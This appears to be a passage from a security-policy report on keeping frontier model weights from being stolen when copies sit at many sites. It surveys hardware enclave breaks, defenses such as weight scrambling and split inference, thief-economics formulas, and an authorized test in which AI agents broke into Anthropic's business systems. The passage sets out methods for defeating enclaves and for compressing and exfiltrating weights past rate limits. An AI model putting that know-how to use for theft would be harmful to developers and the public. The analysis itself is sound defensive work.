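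Intel and AMD do not dispute the results, but both consider such physical attacks out of scope. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) says the research does not change the company's position, which it also applies to Battering RAM and WireTap. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says that AMD plans no mitigations for TEE.fail, for the same reason. An earlier AMD bulletin, *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*, responds similarly to what appears to be Battering RAM. The companies' position would presumably cover DDRop too.

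A software update would not help much because, according to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has indicated that it cannot change the memory encryption of existing processors this way. The older SGX design for personal computers had stronger protection but covered only 512 megabytes of memory. Intel weakened the encryption to cover up to a terabyte in servers, so a machine large enough for a frontier model has the weaker encryption.

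The manufacturers' position is reasonable for a cloud data center, where the operator provides the guards and the hardware mainly has to stop hackers and other customers. It is much less reassuring for a server in a customer's basement, where the people with physical access are among the potential thieves. There the developer needs locks, cameras and inspections to protect against attacks that the chip's guarantee excludes. AWS's AI Factories may be different, but none of the four teams tested AWS's Nitro hardware, so their experiments provide no evidence of its strength.

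### Attacks that need no visit

Several attacks from 2026 work through software alone. They assume that the attacker controls the hypervisor, the program that runs a server's virtual machines. Sealed hardware is supposed to withstand such an attacker. *Mior* (2026) shows that a malicious hypervisor can read and change protected memory on AMD's system or forge attestations. Like the earlier *Fabricked* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, 2026), it exploits the connections between parts of the processor. *SKYFALL* describes a third way to recover data from AMD's protected virtual machines, partly through gaps in the fixes for an earlier attack.

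Software attacks are also general breaks, and in some respects they are more worrying, because an intruder might use them from another country and at several sites on the same night. But manufacturers do try to fix them. AMD has responded to several of them with updates that raise the version number in a machine's attestation. A developer can then refuse to send keys to any machine that reports an old version, which gives customers a strong incentive to update.

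Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, defeated this safeguard on Milan, AMD's first generation of processors with SEV-SNP. They extracted the secret from which each chip derives its attestation keys, so an attacker can forge a valid report for any version. Part of their attack exploited a flaw that AMD had acknowledged in 2021 without publishing technical details. A developer could reject all Milan processors, but some customers would then have to replace their servers.

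Such flaws do not seem rare. Shen and Qin's survey of earlier work includes at least eight software attacks on SEV-SNP from 2024 to 2026. Adding *Mior*, *SKYFALL* and their own attack makes at least eleven in about three years, or nearly four a year. This rate suggests that sealed hardware has usually had at least one serious flaw that nobody had yet made public. It is not an estimate of the shared risk c in the formula for leakage probability, because c includes only flaws that thieves find and use.

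A flaw can remain unfixed for months after a friendly researcher finds it. Shen and Qin reported the first part of their attack to AMD on January 6, 2026, and AMD asked them to keep it secret until May 12. Secrecy gives the manufacturer time to prepare a response, but anyone who discovers the same flaw in the meantime can use it against sites that don't know about it.

### A model from an Android phone

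Consumer devices illustrate what can happen when millions of people have a copy of a model. SafetyCore is an Android service that Google introduced in November 2024 to detect nudity in images, so that its messaging app can blur them. Its model runs on the phone to keep the images private. In *Breaking SafetyCore*, Guyomard, Mauvisseau and Paindavoine (2025) recovered the model from a Pixel 6 and used it to find small changes to images that make the filter fail.

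The attack required only one phone. Any other phone with the same version of the model has the same weights, so the altered images would presumably work there too. The extraction method is also fairly general, because most apps store their models in one of a few standard formats that are easy to recognize.

This case is weak evidence about the site risk at thirty guarded data centers. Google had stored the file unencrypted, so the researchers did not have to defeat sealed hardware, guards or monitoring. The model is small and only sorts pictures into a few categories. Losing it would hurt Google far less than losing a frontier model, so Google had little reason to protect it well. Guyomard and colleagues argue that encryption would not have been enough, because someone with full control of a phone can capture a model as the app loads it. Their argument supports the assumption that anything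 held by millions of anonymous people will leak.

### Flaws in common software

Ordinary software can also give many sites the same weakness. Most websites use the programming language PHP, for example, so a serious flaw in it would force a newspaper, a hospital and a hobbyist to update at once, even if they had nothing else in common. Somebody can also plant a flaw on purpose. *CloakLM* cites the backdoor in XZ Utils, where one compromised software package opened network access to otherwise isolated machines.

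Releasing a fix may put sites that update late in more danger than before, because attackers can compare the new version of the program with the old one to find the flaw.

A late update is riskier for a developer protecting model weights than for most others. Attackers may overlook one website among millions, but a thief who wants a particular model will look for the one site that has not updated.

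AI could help both thieves and defenders. Defenders can use it to find flaws before thieves do, but finding a flaw protects a site only after somebody has written a fix and the site has installed it. If AI makes flaws much easier to find but only a little easier to fix, sites could spend more time exposed to flaws that somebody already knows about.

### Identical or varied sites

Identical sites share every flaw in their common design, but one team can test a fix once and install it everywhere. Suppose 50 sites have a newly published flaw, and each has a 0.02% chance per day of losing the weights until it installs the fix. If the developer updates them all after one day, the chance that at least one site leaks them is 1%. If the updates take two weeks because every customer has its own software and approval process, the chance is 13%. Air-gapped machines may be among the slowest to update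 because someone has to carry the update in, although internet attackers can't reach them in the meantime.

If sites differ in design, a single flaw opens only some of them. Whether this helps depends on what the sites hold. The table assumes that a company divides its sites equally among one, two or four designs, and that each design has an independent 5% chance per year that thieves find and use a flaw that opens every site of that design.

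| Number of designs | Average share of sites lost | Chance of losing every site | Chance of losing at least one site |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 5% | 0.25% | 9.8% |
| 4 | 5% | 0.0006% | 18.5% |

If each site protects its own customers' data, variety makes sense because the company loses the same share of its sites on average but is much less likely to lose them all in one year. If every site holds the same weights, only the last column matters, and variety makes that figure worse.

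Even a developer that can't tell which of two designs is safer would face a lower risk on average by picking one with a coin toss and using it everywhere than by using both. With both in use, the risk is at least as high as with the worse one alone. Spending some money to find out which design is stronger would be better still.

The table assumes that thieves who find a flaw always use it on at least one site before the developer can react. Variety does less harm if they have to attack sites one by one while the developer installs a fix. Two designs then produce twice as many emergencies, but each affects half as many sites, so the total exposure is about the same. Variety still does harm if engineers take longer to fix two systems than one.

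There is also a good argument for a second design. When somebody publishes a serious flaw, the safest response is to wipe the weights from the affected machines until a fix is ready. A developer with only one design would have to shut down its whole service to do this, so it might take the risk and keep running. With a second design and enough spare capacity, it could move its customers to the unaffected sites and wipe the vulnerable ones within hours. Whether this outweighs the extra flaws that a second design brings depends on how quickly the developer would act and how often flaws become public before thieves use them.

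The same reasoning applies to administrator accounts. If each of 60 data centers had its own account that could read the weights, and each account had an independent 1% chance of being stolen per year, the chance of losing at least one in a year would be 45%. A single account controlling all 60 is safer for the weights as long as its risk stays well below 45%, and the developer can protect one account extremely well. Separate accounts are better for keeping the service running, because an intruder who stole one could shut down only one data center.

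Developers get some of the disadvantages of both approaches. *CloakLM* notes that the clusters where companies train models are fairly uniform and tightly controlled, while the sites that serve them vary much more. This gives a thief more chances to find a poorly protected site. Yet NVIDIA supplies about 92% of AI chips by *CloakLM*'s figure, and Chuang and colleagues say that TEE.fail affects nearly all commercially available sealed hardware for servers. A flaw in such widely used equipment could therefore affect sites that otherwise have little in common.

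## How a model's value changes the effort to steal it

The leakage formula treats each site's risk as a fixed number, but thieves try harder when the target is worth more. A gang that would spend $20,000 to get a bank's customer records might spend a hundred times as much to get a frontier model from the same machine room. It would also look for an easier site first. Installing a more valuable model therefore raises the site's risk even if the locks and guards stay the same.

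### Four kinds of value

Stealing a model saves a thief the cost of training one. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts estimates of the cost of the most expensive training run to date. By July 2026 the estimated cost had reached hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times that of GPT-4 in 2023. These estimates cover only hardware and energy. Epoch AI, the research group whose data the chart uses, found in 2024 that staff accounted for 29 to 49% of the cost of developing a frontier model. If that still holds, a model with $500 million in hardware and energy costs would cost between $700 million and $1 billion in total.

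Epoch AI found that final training runs made up a minority of research computing costs at three companies, including the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai. A thief also avoids paying for the earlier experiments, including the failed ones. But an honest competitor can skip some of those experiments by learning from published work, so a developer's whole research budget would overstate what a thief saves.

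A company that could train an equally good model for $700 million has little reason to spend $800 million to steal one, unless it is in a hurry. A criminal group without chips or researchers cannot train one, so the cost of training does not limit what it would pay to steal one.

Commercial value is what a rival could earn with the stolen model. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, put Anthropic's annual recurring revenue above $65 billion. A thief could capture only a little of this, because it would need chips to serve customers, and most businesses would avoid a supplier that lawsuits might shut down. Taking 1% of the revenue for six months would still bring in $325 million. But Cloutier and colleagues think two downloadable models, GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, can do many of the programming tasks behind Anthropic's growth. Many companies may therefore see no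 need to steal a model.

Strategic value, meaning what a state gains in espionage, war or its own AI research, has no market price. The highest class of attacker in RAND's ranking can spend up to $1 billion on one operation. This figure indicates what the most capable states could afford, but not how much they value a model.

Most thieves gain nothing from the harm a stolen model does to the public, though terrorists and blackmailers are exceptions. A gang that rents out a stolen model earns no extra money if a customer uses it to shut down a hospital. A model that is very good at writing advertisements could attract many thieves and do little damage if stolen, while one that could help make a biological weapon might attract few thieves and do enormous damage. The developer needs to know both how much effort thieves are likely to make and how much harm a theft is likely to cause, because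 neither is a good guide to the other.

### What a calculating thief would spend

A simple formula shows how value affects effort. Suppose a thief spends e on an attack and gains V if it succeeds. Let d be the strength of the site's defenses, measured as the amount a thief would have to spend for an even chance of success. The probability of success is e/(e + d), a form that economists often use for contests such as lobbying. The thief's expected profit is then

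V × e/(e + d) − e

Each extra dollar raises the chance of success by less than the one before. The thief should stop when another dollar brings in exactly one dollar of expected gain, which happens when (e + d)² = Vd. The best amount to spend is therefore

e = √(Vd) − d

and the chance of success is 1 − √(d/V). If V is no greater than d, an attack isn't worth even a dollar. The table uses d = $10 million.

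| Value to the thief | Best spend | Chance of success | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | $0 | 0% | $0 |
| $20 million | $4.1 million | 29% | $1.7 million |
| $40 million | $10 million | 50% | $10 million |
| $100 million | $22 million | 68% | $47 million |
| $1 billion | $90 million | 90% | $810 million |
| $10 billion | $306 million | 97% | $9.4 billion |

The defenses are the same in every row. They completely deter a thief who values the model at $10 million but are nearly useless against one who values it at $1 billion.

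To hold the chance of a successful theft at s, the developer needs defenses of strength d = (1 − s)² × V, where V is the model's value. Holding the chance at 50% requires d to be 25% of V, and holding it at 10% requires 81%. For any fixed s, d is proportional to V, so a model worth ten times as much needs defenses ten times as strong.

The developer's budget may not have to grow as fast, because d measures the thief's costs. Good encryption can cost a developer a few thousand dollars and force a thief to spend millions. Guards probably give less protection per dollar, since a thief may be able to bribe one for less than the guard earns in a year.

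The formula also shows why a thief picks the weakest site. Suppose a model is worth $1 billion to a thief, and d is $100 million at the developer's own data center but $10 million at a bank. The thief's expected profit is $468 million from attacking the data center and $810 million from attacking the bank, so the thief chooses the bank and has a 90% chance of success. Doubling the data center's defenses would not change this. Raising d at the bank to $100 million would cut the thief's chance of success to 68%.

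Having more sites helps the thief even if they are all equally strong. With n independent sites, the best strategy is to divide the money equally among them, and the chance of getting the weights from at least one becomes

1 − (d/V)^(n/(n + 1))

For a model worth $40 million with d = $10 million at each site, the chance of theft rises from 50% with one site to 72% with ten. With ten sites, the thief spends $13.4 million in total, or about $1.3 million per site. The formula probably exaggerates the benefit of spreading the money, because it makes the first dollars spent at each site the most productive. Real operations have a minimum size, so a small sum may buy nothing.

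### What the formula leaves out

The threat of punishment may deter thieves. Someone who expects a profit of $10 million should give up if the expected penalty is larger than that, for example a one-in-three chance of losing $40 million. Deterring a thief who expects $810 million is much harder. A state may be harder still to deter, because it can deny involvement and can't be sent to prison.

The formula also treats an attack as a single bet, but real attacks happen in steps. A developer who notices an intruder early can block the next step, which wastes the money the thief has already spent, and then strengthen the other sites. Good monitoring therefore matters more than the formula implies. But a thief who stays hidden can learn from a failure and try again.

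The largest omission is that states have already paid for many of their tools. RAND's budgets for a single operation by its two highest classes of attacker are in addition to existing state resources. Once an agency has trained its hackers and collected unpublished software flaws for other purposes, using them against one more target costs relatively little. Suppose its existing tools are as effective as $40 million of spending by a newcomer. Against $10 million of defenses, the agency has an 80% chance of success before it spends anything more, so even a model worth $5 million could be a tempting target.

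An agency that uses one of these tools risks losing it for other targets, because the developer may discover how the agency got in and software companies may then fix the flaw. Agencies therefore have a reason to save their best tools for the most valuable targets. The effort a state makes still depends on the model's value, but less directly than the formula implies.

Attacks are also getting cheaper. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page lists an October 2026 experiment with Z.ai's GLM 5.3. The model turned published Firefox security fixes that had not yet reached users into working attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. If AI halved the cost of every step in a theft, a defense worth $10 million would be worth only $5 million, and the chance of stealing a model worth $40 million would rise from 50% to 65%. This is an upper estimate of the change because defenders can also use AI.

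### How quickly the value fades

A stolen model loses much of its commercial value once a free one is equally good. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best downloadable models had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January. The estimate uses an index that combines many tests, on which the gap was eight points, similar to the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

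Other estimates are longer. In October 2026 Epoch AI put the lag in hacking ability at six to seven months. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on tests with private questions. The private tests may be the better guide, because developers can't train their models on the questions. A range of four to ten months seems reasonable, depending on what the thief wants the model for.

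Suppose a gang could earn $10 million a month by renting out a stolen model until a free model matches it. If the free model arrives four months after release, the stolen weights are worth $40 million on release day, and the gang has a 50% chance of stealing them from a site with d = $10 million. After two months the weights are worth $20 million, and the chance falls to 29%. After three months they are worth $10 million, and the gang has no reason to attack. If the free model instead takes nine months to arrive, the weights are worth $90 million at release, the initial chance is 67%, and an attack remains worthwhile for eight months.

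If the main concern is commercial theft, a developer may need to protect the weights for months rather than years. With 100 independent sites, each with a 0.1% risk of a leak per year, the probability of at least one leak is 3.3% over four months and 9.5% over a year. But protection has to start before release, because the weights exist while the developer is testing the model. A thief who takes them during testing gets an even longer head start.

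A state could benefit from a stolen model even after it is out of date. If the model helps the state's researchers build a better one six months sooner, they keep that advantage. The state might also use the model to break into foreign networks and stay there for years. An average lag of four months is a poor measure of the value of such a head start.

Dangerous abilities can last even longer. A model that can guide someone through making a biological weapon will still be able to do so in ten years, however outdated it is. But keeping its weights secret prevents harm only while the same help isn't freely available elsewhere. If a downloadable model with the same ability appears after seven months, the danger to the public remains, but guarding the older weights no longer reduces it much.

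A closed model's weights must therefore stay secret longest when open models catch up in general ability but not in the dangerous one. This could happen if the open models' developers leave the relevant biology out of the training data. A five-year-old closed model might then be worthless to a business but still be one of the few models a terrorist would want. Its developer would have to keep guarding it or delete every copy.

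Hacking ability probably falls somewhere in between. A model loses its advantage as software companies fix the flaws it can find, but hospitals and factories often run software that nobody has updated, so an older model could still be dangerous to them.

### Cheaper ways to get the same abilities

The value of theft also depends on the thief's other options. Suppose the real weights would be worth $100 million to a rival company, and an imitation made by distillation would be worth $60 million. If the company would make the imitation anyway, stealing the weights adds only $40 million. With d = $10 million, it would spend $10 million on the theft instead of $22 million, and its chance of success would be 50% instead of 68%.

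Distillation is less useful to someone who wants capabilities the developer tries to block. If filters stop a model from answering questions about weapons, an imitator cannot easily collect those answers to train on, but a thief who has the weights can run the model without the filters. Distillation may therefore make commercial rivals less likely to steal the weights, while the most dangerous thieves have as much reason to steal them as before.

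### Two incidents in October 2026

Known attempts provide little evidence of how much anyone is spending to steal weights. In October 2026, news broke of two security incidents at leading developers, but neither is known to have given anyone access to the weights.

On September 30, OpenAI found a recording device hidden in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a conference room television, according to ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026). The FBI arrested an OpenAI engineer on October 9, and prosecutors charged the engineer with secretly intercepting conversations. They say cameras showed the engineer near the room several times without permission to use it, and later checking behind the television. OpenAI said it had no indication that the engineer had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data.

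The criminal complaint does not explain what the recordings were for. Conversations in a meeting room would mostly reveal know-how, though they could also help a thief find out who has access to the weights. In October 2024, at least one other developer, Anthropic, was planning regular searches for surveillance devices, along with fake model weights to expose intruders (Anthropic, 2026).

The other incident was an authorized test that led to a dispute. Cathedral, a security startup founded by former staff of the US Department of Government Efficiency, used AI agents to look for flaws under an Anthropic program that invites outside researchers to do so. *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) reports that the agents got in through ordinary business software made by other companies and reached salary details, meeting transcripts and internal messages about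 Anthropic's advanced models. Anthropic confirmed access to a limited set of sales, personnel and IT systems, but said the agents never reached its source code or model weights.

Anthropic also said that Cathedral had spent days trying to break into Anthropic's own software before it turned to the outside products (Tangermann, 2026, *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours*). If so, the attackers switched to an easier route, as the formula predicts. To steal the weights, a thief would also have needed a way from the business systems to the machines that hold them, and the test does not show whether one existed.

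Anthropic accused Cathedral of exaggerating the intrusion's danger to national security and of not disclosing everything it had done, while Cathedral said it had kept its access to data to a minimum. 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026) cites an outside expert, Alex Stamos, who reviewed Cathedral's draft report for the Washington Post. Stamos thought the researchers had found a significant problem and that Anthropic could have managed its software suppliers better. Anthropic's monitoring flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and the company cut off access the same day. A real thief might have taken more care to avoid notice, or might have had to stop once access was cut off.

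### Security promises that depend on capability

Several developers have published frameworks that require stronger protection as their models become more capable. RAND cites Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework as examples. Anthropic's policy shows how such promises work and how they can change.

GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the first version of the policy, from 2023, matched levels of capability with required protections called AI Safety Levels (ASLs). These are separate from RAND's security levels. Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if a model was about to reach a new capability level before the protections were ready.

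By May 2025, Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard required strong protection against "non-state attackers attempting to steal model weights", so stopping intelligence agencies was not its main aim. The standard had previously excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state, but that month Anthropic extended the exclusion to all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. This would include an ordinary employee whom a foreign agency had bribed or blackmailed.

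These exclusions may be realistic, since RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet reliably stop the most capable states. But they leave out thieves who may value the weights most and those who may have the easiest access.

In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* to separate its own plans from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It argued that if a careful developer paused alone, less careful ones would set the pace. The table summarizes the thresholds that concern theft in Version 3.4 of the policy (2026), in force since July.

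| What the model can do | Who should be unable to use stolen weights to cause a catastrophe | Security recommended for the industry | Anthropic's own plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Significantly help people with basic technical training make known types of chemical or biological weapons | Individuals and fairly small teams | Precautions against opportunistic theft, such as central control of outside software | Maintain or improve ASL-3 protections |
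| Replace the rare experts needed to develop new weapons of this kind | Well-funded groups with skilled staff | Roughly SL4 | Protections at least as strong as ASL-3, covering more uses |
| Automate or greatly speed up the work of top research teams in fields such as AI | Anyone, including teams backed by top-tier states | Roughly SL4 | Research on much stronger security; central logs of all critical AI development |

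Anthropic says it cannot commit to the industry-wide recommendations on its own. In its own plan, it does not promise SL4 for any of these thresholds, although it hopes the research will lead to defenses against the best-funded attackers.

Even the recommendation for the last threshold may be too weak. A state might well give top priority to stealing a model that could automate AI research, and SL4 is not meant to stop an operation of that kind. Anthropic partly allows for this by saying that security should match the strongest plausible attackers, though it would not count parties under a credible industry-wide safety regime as threats to each other's weights.

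These thresholds depend on what a model can do, not on how many sites hold it. But a developer that reached SL4 in its own data centers would gain little protection if twenty banks held the same model at SL3. It would have to bring every bank up to SL4 or keep its most capable model out of them.

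## Ways to make a single break less likely or less damaging

A developer can weaken the argument's first premise, that every site holds an equivalent copy, by keeping its most capable model out of the banks. Other measures are meant to stop a stolen copy from working elsewhere, slow its removal or make it traceable. Most help against a hacker in another country, but few against a customer who wants to steal the model.

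### A weaker or older model for exposed sites

Suppose a developer runs its best model in ten of its own data centers and gives twenty banks last year's model. If each site has a 1% annual risk of a leak, the best model has a 9.6% chance of leaking each year, compared with 26% if all thirty sites held it. The older model has an 18% chance of leaking, but losing it would do less harm. Thieves also have less reason to attack the banks, so the risk there should fall.

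This takes no special hardware, and the regional limits on Anthropic's strongest models in AWS AI Factories may already serve this purpose.

An older model is a worse product, and competition from free models limits how old it can be. Free models are only about four to ten months behind the best closed ones, so a bank could probably download something better than a year-old closed model. A three-month-old model would still sell, but thieves would still want it. There are perhaps a few months when a model is less attractive to thieves and still good enough for customers.

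A developer could also leave out particular abilities instead of making the whole model weaker. A law firm doesn't need virology, so the developer could train the firm's copy without that material. It would be harder for a thief to restore the missing knowledge than to remove trained-in refusals. But the developer would have to pay to train a separate model, and this wouldn't work for dangerous abilities that customers want, such as finding flaws in software.

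### Keeping part of the model at a central site

A language model is a stack of layers, each of which passes a list of numbers to the next, and the layers can run in different places. *Privacy-Aware Split Inference with Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a system in which the user's own computer runs the first two and last two layers of Mistral 7B, a small open model, and a cloud server runs the 28 in between. A thief who copied everything on the user's computer would get four of the 32 layers.

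The split makes the model slower because it writes one token at a time, and the numbers for each token have to travel to the server and back. If a round trip takes 20 milliseconds, a 500-token answer takes 10 seconds longer. Speculative decoding can reduce the delay by guessing several tokens ahead, so the server can check them in one trip.

The customer may also lose some privacy, and privacy is often the reason for wanting the model on site. The server receives about 8 kilobytes of intermediate numbers per token instead of the text. The system's designers argue that a server can't tell which words these numbers stand for without the parts of the model that convert between the two, but a developer that trained the model has those parts. *What Does the Server See?* (2026) examines how private information can leak in a similar arrangement. A regulator that forbids a bank to send customer data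 out of the building might also object to sending these numbers.

This arrangement also leaves most of the computing to the central site. In *SLIP*, Refael, Hakim and colleagues (2024) instead have the customer's machine do most of it, while a central site keeps the small part of the model that matters most. They assume a thief has unlimited physical access to the customer's machine and full control of its software.

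Most of a layer's work consists of multiplying its input by a matrix, a large table of weights. A standard technique, singular value decomposition, breaks the matrix down into patterns and ranks them by strength. The central site keeps the strongest few, C, and the customer gets the remainder, D, so the full matrix is W = C + D. An input a then goes through the layer like this:

1. The central site adds fresh random numbers r to a and sends the sum to the customer's machine.
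2. The customer's machine computes D(a + r) and sends back the result.
3. The central site subtracts Dr, which it worked out in advance, and adds Ca. This gives Wa, from which it computes the layer's output.

Without the random numbers, a customer could record enough of a layer's inputs and outputs to solve for the missing weights with ordinary algebra. *SLIP-SEC* (Jain, Lokam and colleagues, 2025) proved that when the random numbers are used, a customer who follows the procedure learns nothing from the messages beyond the model's input and answer. The numbers have to be fresh each time. *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (2026) reports a full leak of the weights from a related design that drew its random noise from a fixed set.

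The proof covers the messages but not the part of the model that the customer already has. Jain and colleagues assume that this part helps a thief no more than the model's answers would, which only experiments on real models can test. Refael and colleagues report that retraining the exposed part restored only some of its performance, and less when more of the model stayed at the central site. A state could probably retrain it for much longer than they did.

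For each token, SLIP needs at least one round trip for every layer it splits. With ten such layers and 20 milliseconds per trip, a 500-token answer takes at least 100 seconds longer, which might be fine for sorting documents overnight but not for a conversation. Neither kind of split works on an air-gapped machine, so a defense ministry that wants to run the model offline couldn't use either.

In return, the developer regains something close to the ability to recall the model. If thieves take the customer's part, the developer can refuse to compute the rest for them.

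### Scrambling the weights for each machine

A developer can also leave a complete model at each site and try to make a stolen copy useless. Three recent designs do this by scrambling the weights, but they guard against different kinds of thieves.

*CloakLM* guards against people who can read an AI chip's memory or the traffic to it, such as a technician or another tenant of the data center. Software normally stores weights in long unbroken stretches, which makes them easy to piece together. *CloakLM* scatters the weights and can keep moving them. Its designers rebuilt up to 11 gigabytes of a model from an unprotected server's memory in about eight hours, but with the weights scattered, they could not rebuild even 64 megabytes in that time. The system also fills the connection to the chip with dummy traffic, so copying 48 gigabytes takes more than 8 minutes instead of 45 seconds. At that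 rate a terabyte would take about three hours, so the dummy traffic alone would not stop a thief who had that much time.

*Amulet* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) assumes that the device's owner is trying to steal the weights. Sealed hardware in the owner's laptop decrypts the weights, scrambles them by multiplying them by secret random matrices, and passes only the result to the ordinary graphics chip. For each question, the sealed hardware scrambles the input to match and unscrambles the answer. The paper offers a proof that the scrambled weights reveal nothing about the originals if the matrices are random enough.

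*LoREnc* (Ahn, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) removes the strongest patterns from each matrix, as SLIP does, and moves them into small add-on files. The essential pieces of those files stay in sealed hardware as keys. Without the keys, an image generator produced shapeless pictures and a language model kept repeating the same word.

| | CloakLM | Amulet | LoREnc |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed thief | Can read memory or wiring but doesn't control the server's software | Owns the device and controls everything except the sealed hardware | Has the stored files but not the keys |
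| Extra time | None measurable in normal use; about 1.1 seconds per gigabyte at startup | 2.8 to 4.8 times as long per answer | Under 1% |
| Extra storage | None | Up to about triple the original size | Under 1% |
| Tested on | Language models with 8 to 30 billion weights | Image classifiers and language models up to GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion weights) | Mainly the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 |

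Amulet's slowdown makes it a poor fit for frontier models. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) found that sealed hardware reduced language models' throughput by only 4 to 7%, so operators of servers with sealed AI chips have little reason to scramble the weights as well. Amulet makes more sense for laptops, whose graphics chips lack this protection.

LoREnc adds almost no overhead, but a thief can undo much of the damage by retraining the model. Removing the patterns cut a score for how well pictures match their descriptions from 0.267 to 0.118. Retraining on 100,000 samples raised it to 0.231, recovering about three quarters of the loss. Ahn and colleagues stopped after one pass through the data, but a thief could train for longer. The recovery is also a reason for caution about SLIP, though SLIP may remove more of the model.

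Suppose each of twenty banks holds a differently scrambled copy of a model's weights. A file from one bank won't run on another bank's machine, but all twenty files encode the same weights, so a thief who recovers the plain weights at one bank can run them anywhere. Scrambling has the same limit as giving each machine its own key.

In Amulet, the unscrambled weights exist briefly inside each device's sealed hardware. Mao and colleagues note that the developer could scramble them centrally instead. The sealed hardware would still need the secret matrices, and a thief who had both these and the scrambled file could work out the weights. Both Amulet and LoREnc therefore fail if someone defeats the sealed hardware, as several teams have done.

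A thief may not have to do that. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection*, attacked five published scrambling schemes using models with up to 1.5 billion weights. The models they rebuilt were about 90% accurate on average, compared with 91% for an attacker who had the real weights and 63% for one who ignored the scrambled weights. They did not test Amulet or LoREnc. Their attack also started from the public model that the developer had adapted, and frontier models usually aren't adapted from a public model.

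One of the five schemes, ArrowCloak, dates from 2025. *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* (2026) describes a separate attack on it that needs neither training data nor queries to the model, so two teams had broken the scheme within about a year. Zhou and colleagues propose a stronger scheme, but they tested it only against the attack they had already built.

The best defense of this kind would be a usage control inside the model itself, as *Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free* proposes. It would make the second premise false only if a thief who can change every weight still couldn't remove the control. Cryptographers can in theory scramble a program so thoroughly that nobody can find a license check inside it, but this is far from feasible for a model with a trillion weights. Jain and colleagues cite an estimate that even a trivial program that combines 32 bits into one would take 23.5 minutes to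 scramble, and the result would fill 11.6 gigabytes and take 77 seconds per run.

### Limiting how fast data can leave

A thief who has reached the weights over a network still has to get them out before anyone notices. Copying the two terabytes of a trillion-weight model takes 2.3 days at 10 megabytes a second and 231 days at 100 kilobytes a second. Sixteenfold compression would cut the slower transfer to about 14 days.

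The limit on outgoing data can be very low because text takes up so little space. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) assumes that an average user receives ten pages a day, or about 30 kilobytes. A bank with 5,000 users would then need 150 megabytes a day. Even if the developer allowed ten times that, copying out two terabytes of weights would take 3.7 years, or 83 days with sixteenfold compression.

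Brown and colleagues found that a thief can compress weights more than an honest user would, because the thief doesn't have to run the compressed file and can repair the model with extra training later. They tested two small open models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam where random guessing scores about 25%.

| Model and original score | Bits per weight | Compression from 16 bits | Score after repair |
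|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B, 56.5 | 2.03 | 8 times | 55.5 |
| | 1.15 | 14 times | 54.9 |
| | 0.58 | 28 times | 48.4 |
| Qwen2-7B, 70.5 | 3.01 | 5 times | 65.5 |
| | 2.26 | 7 times | 61.2 |
| | 1.5 | 11 times | 48.5 |

They describe the 1.15-bit result as sixteenfold compression, which slightly overstates it. The larger model did worse, perhaps because they repaired it with only 50 million tokens of training instead of a billion. They also suggest that a third model, Llama-3-70B, might shrink 160 times, but they measured only how much its weights changed and did not run full tests of its abilities. So it is uncertain how far a frontier model would compress. If the developer already stores the model at four bits per weight, compressing it to 1.15 bits would make it only about 3.5 times smaller.

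Brown and colleagues also estimate how long a theft would take if the thief had to hide the data in a service's normal output. For a model with 1.8 trillion weights and a service that sends only text, their figures imply about 6,000 days without compression and 188 days with 32-fold compression. If the developer has a 0.1% chance of noticing each day, compression raises the thief's chance of finishing from 0.2% to 83%. Better monitoring that raised the daily chance of detection to 2% would reduce the chance of finishing the compressed transfer to about 2%. If the average user also receives one image a day, the compressed transfer takes less than four days. Brown and colleagues therefore suggest keeping the machines that hold the language model separate from those that send out images and sound.

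Two ways to make the weights themselves harder to steal have been tested. Training a model to resist compression made the file only 3 to 10% larger, so a theft that would have taken 14 days would take about 16 at most. The other method changes the weights regularly without changing the model's answers, so that pieces stolen at different times don't fit together. An attacker can get around this with little effort for a single layer, though recovering a whole model seems much harder.

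All these figures assume that the thief is outside the building and can't carry the weights out on a drive. A developer can enforce a limit in its own data center because it controls the cables. At a bank, the device that enforces the limit is in the bank's basement, where staff could unplug it or connect another machine in front of it. A thief there could also copy the weights directly onto a drive.

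The developer could instead put the limit into the approved code inside sealed hardware, but then anyone who defeats the hardware also gets past the limit. AWS runs the equipment in its AI Factories, so it may be able to enforce a limit there against anyone without physical access to the racks. In other buildings, the limit mainly stops remote hackers, and only if the customer leaves it in place.

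### Fingerprinting each copy

A developer can give each site a slightly different version of the weights to help trace a leaked copy to its source. If every site holds an identical file, the copy itself doesn't show where it came from.

One method hides a label in a copy of the weights, recording when and where the copy was made. Brown and colleagues did this by making tiny changes to one layer, which took a tenth of a second on one AI chip. They could still read the label without errors after training the model on another 1.2 million tokens, but they did not test deliberate attempts to remove it. A thief who compressed the weights and repaired them with a billion tokens of training would also disturb the label much more than this test did.

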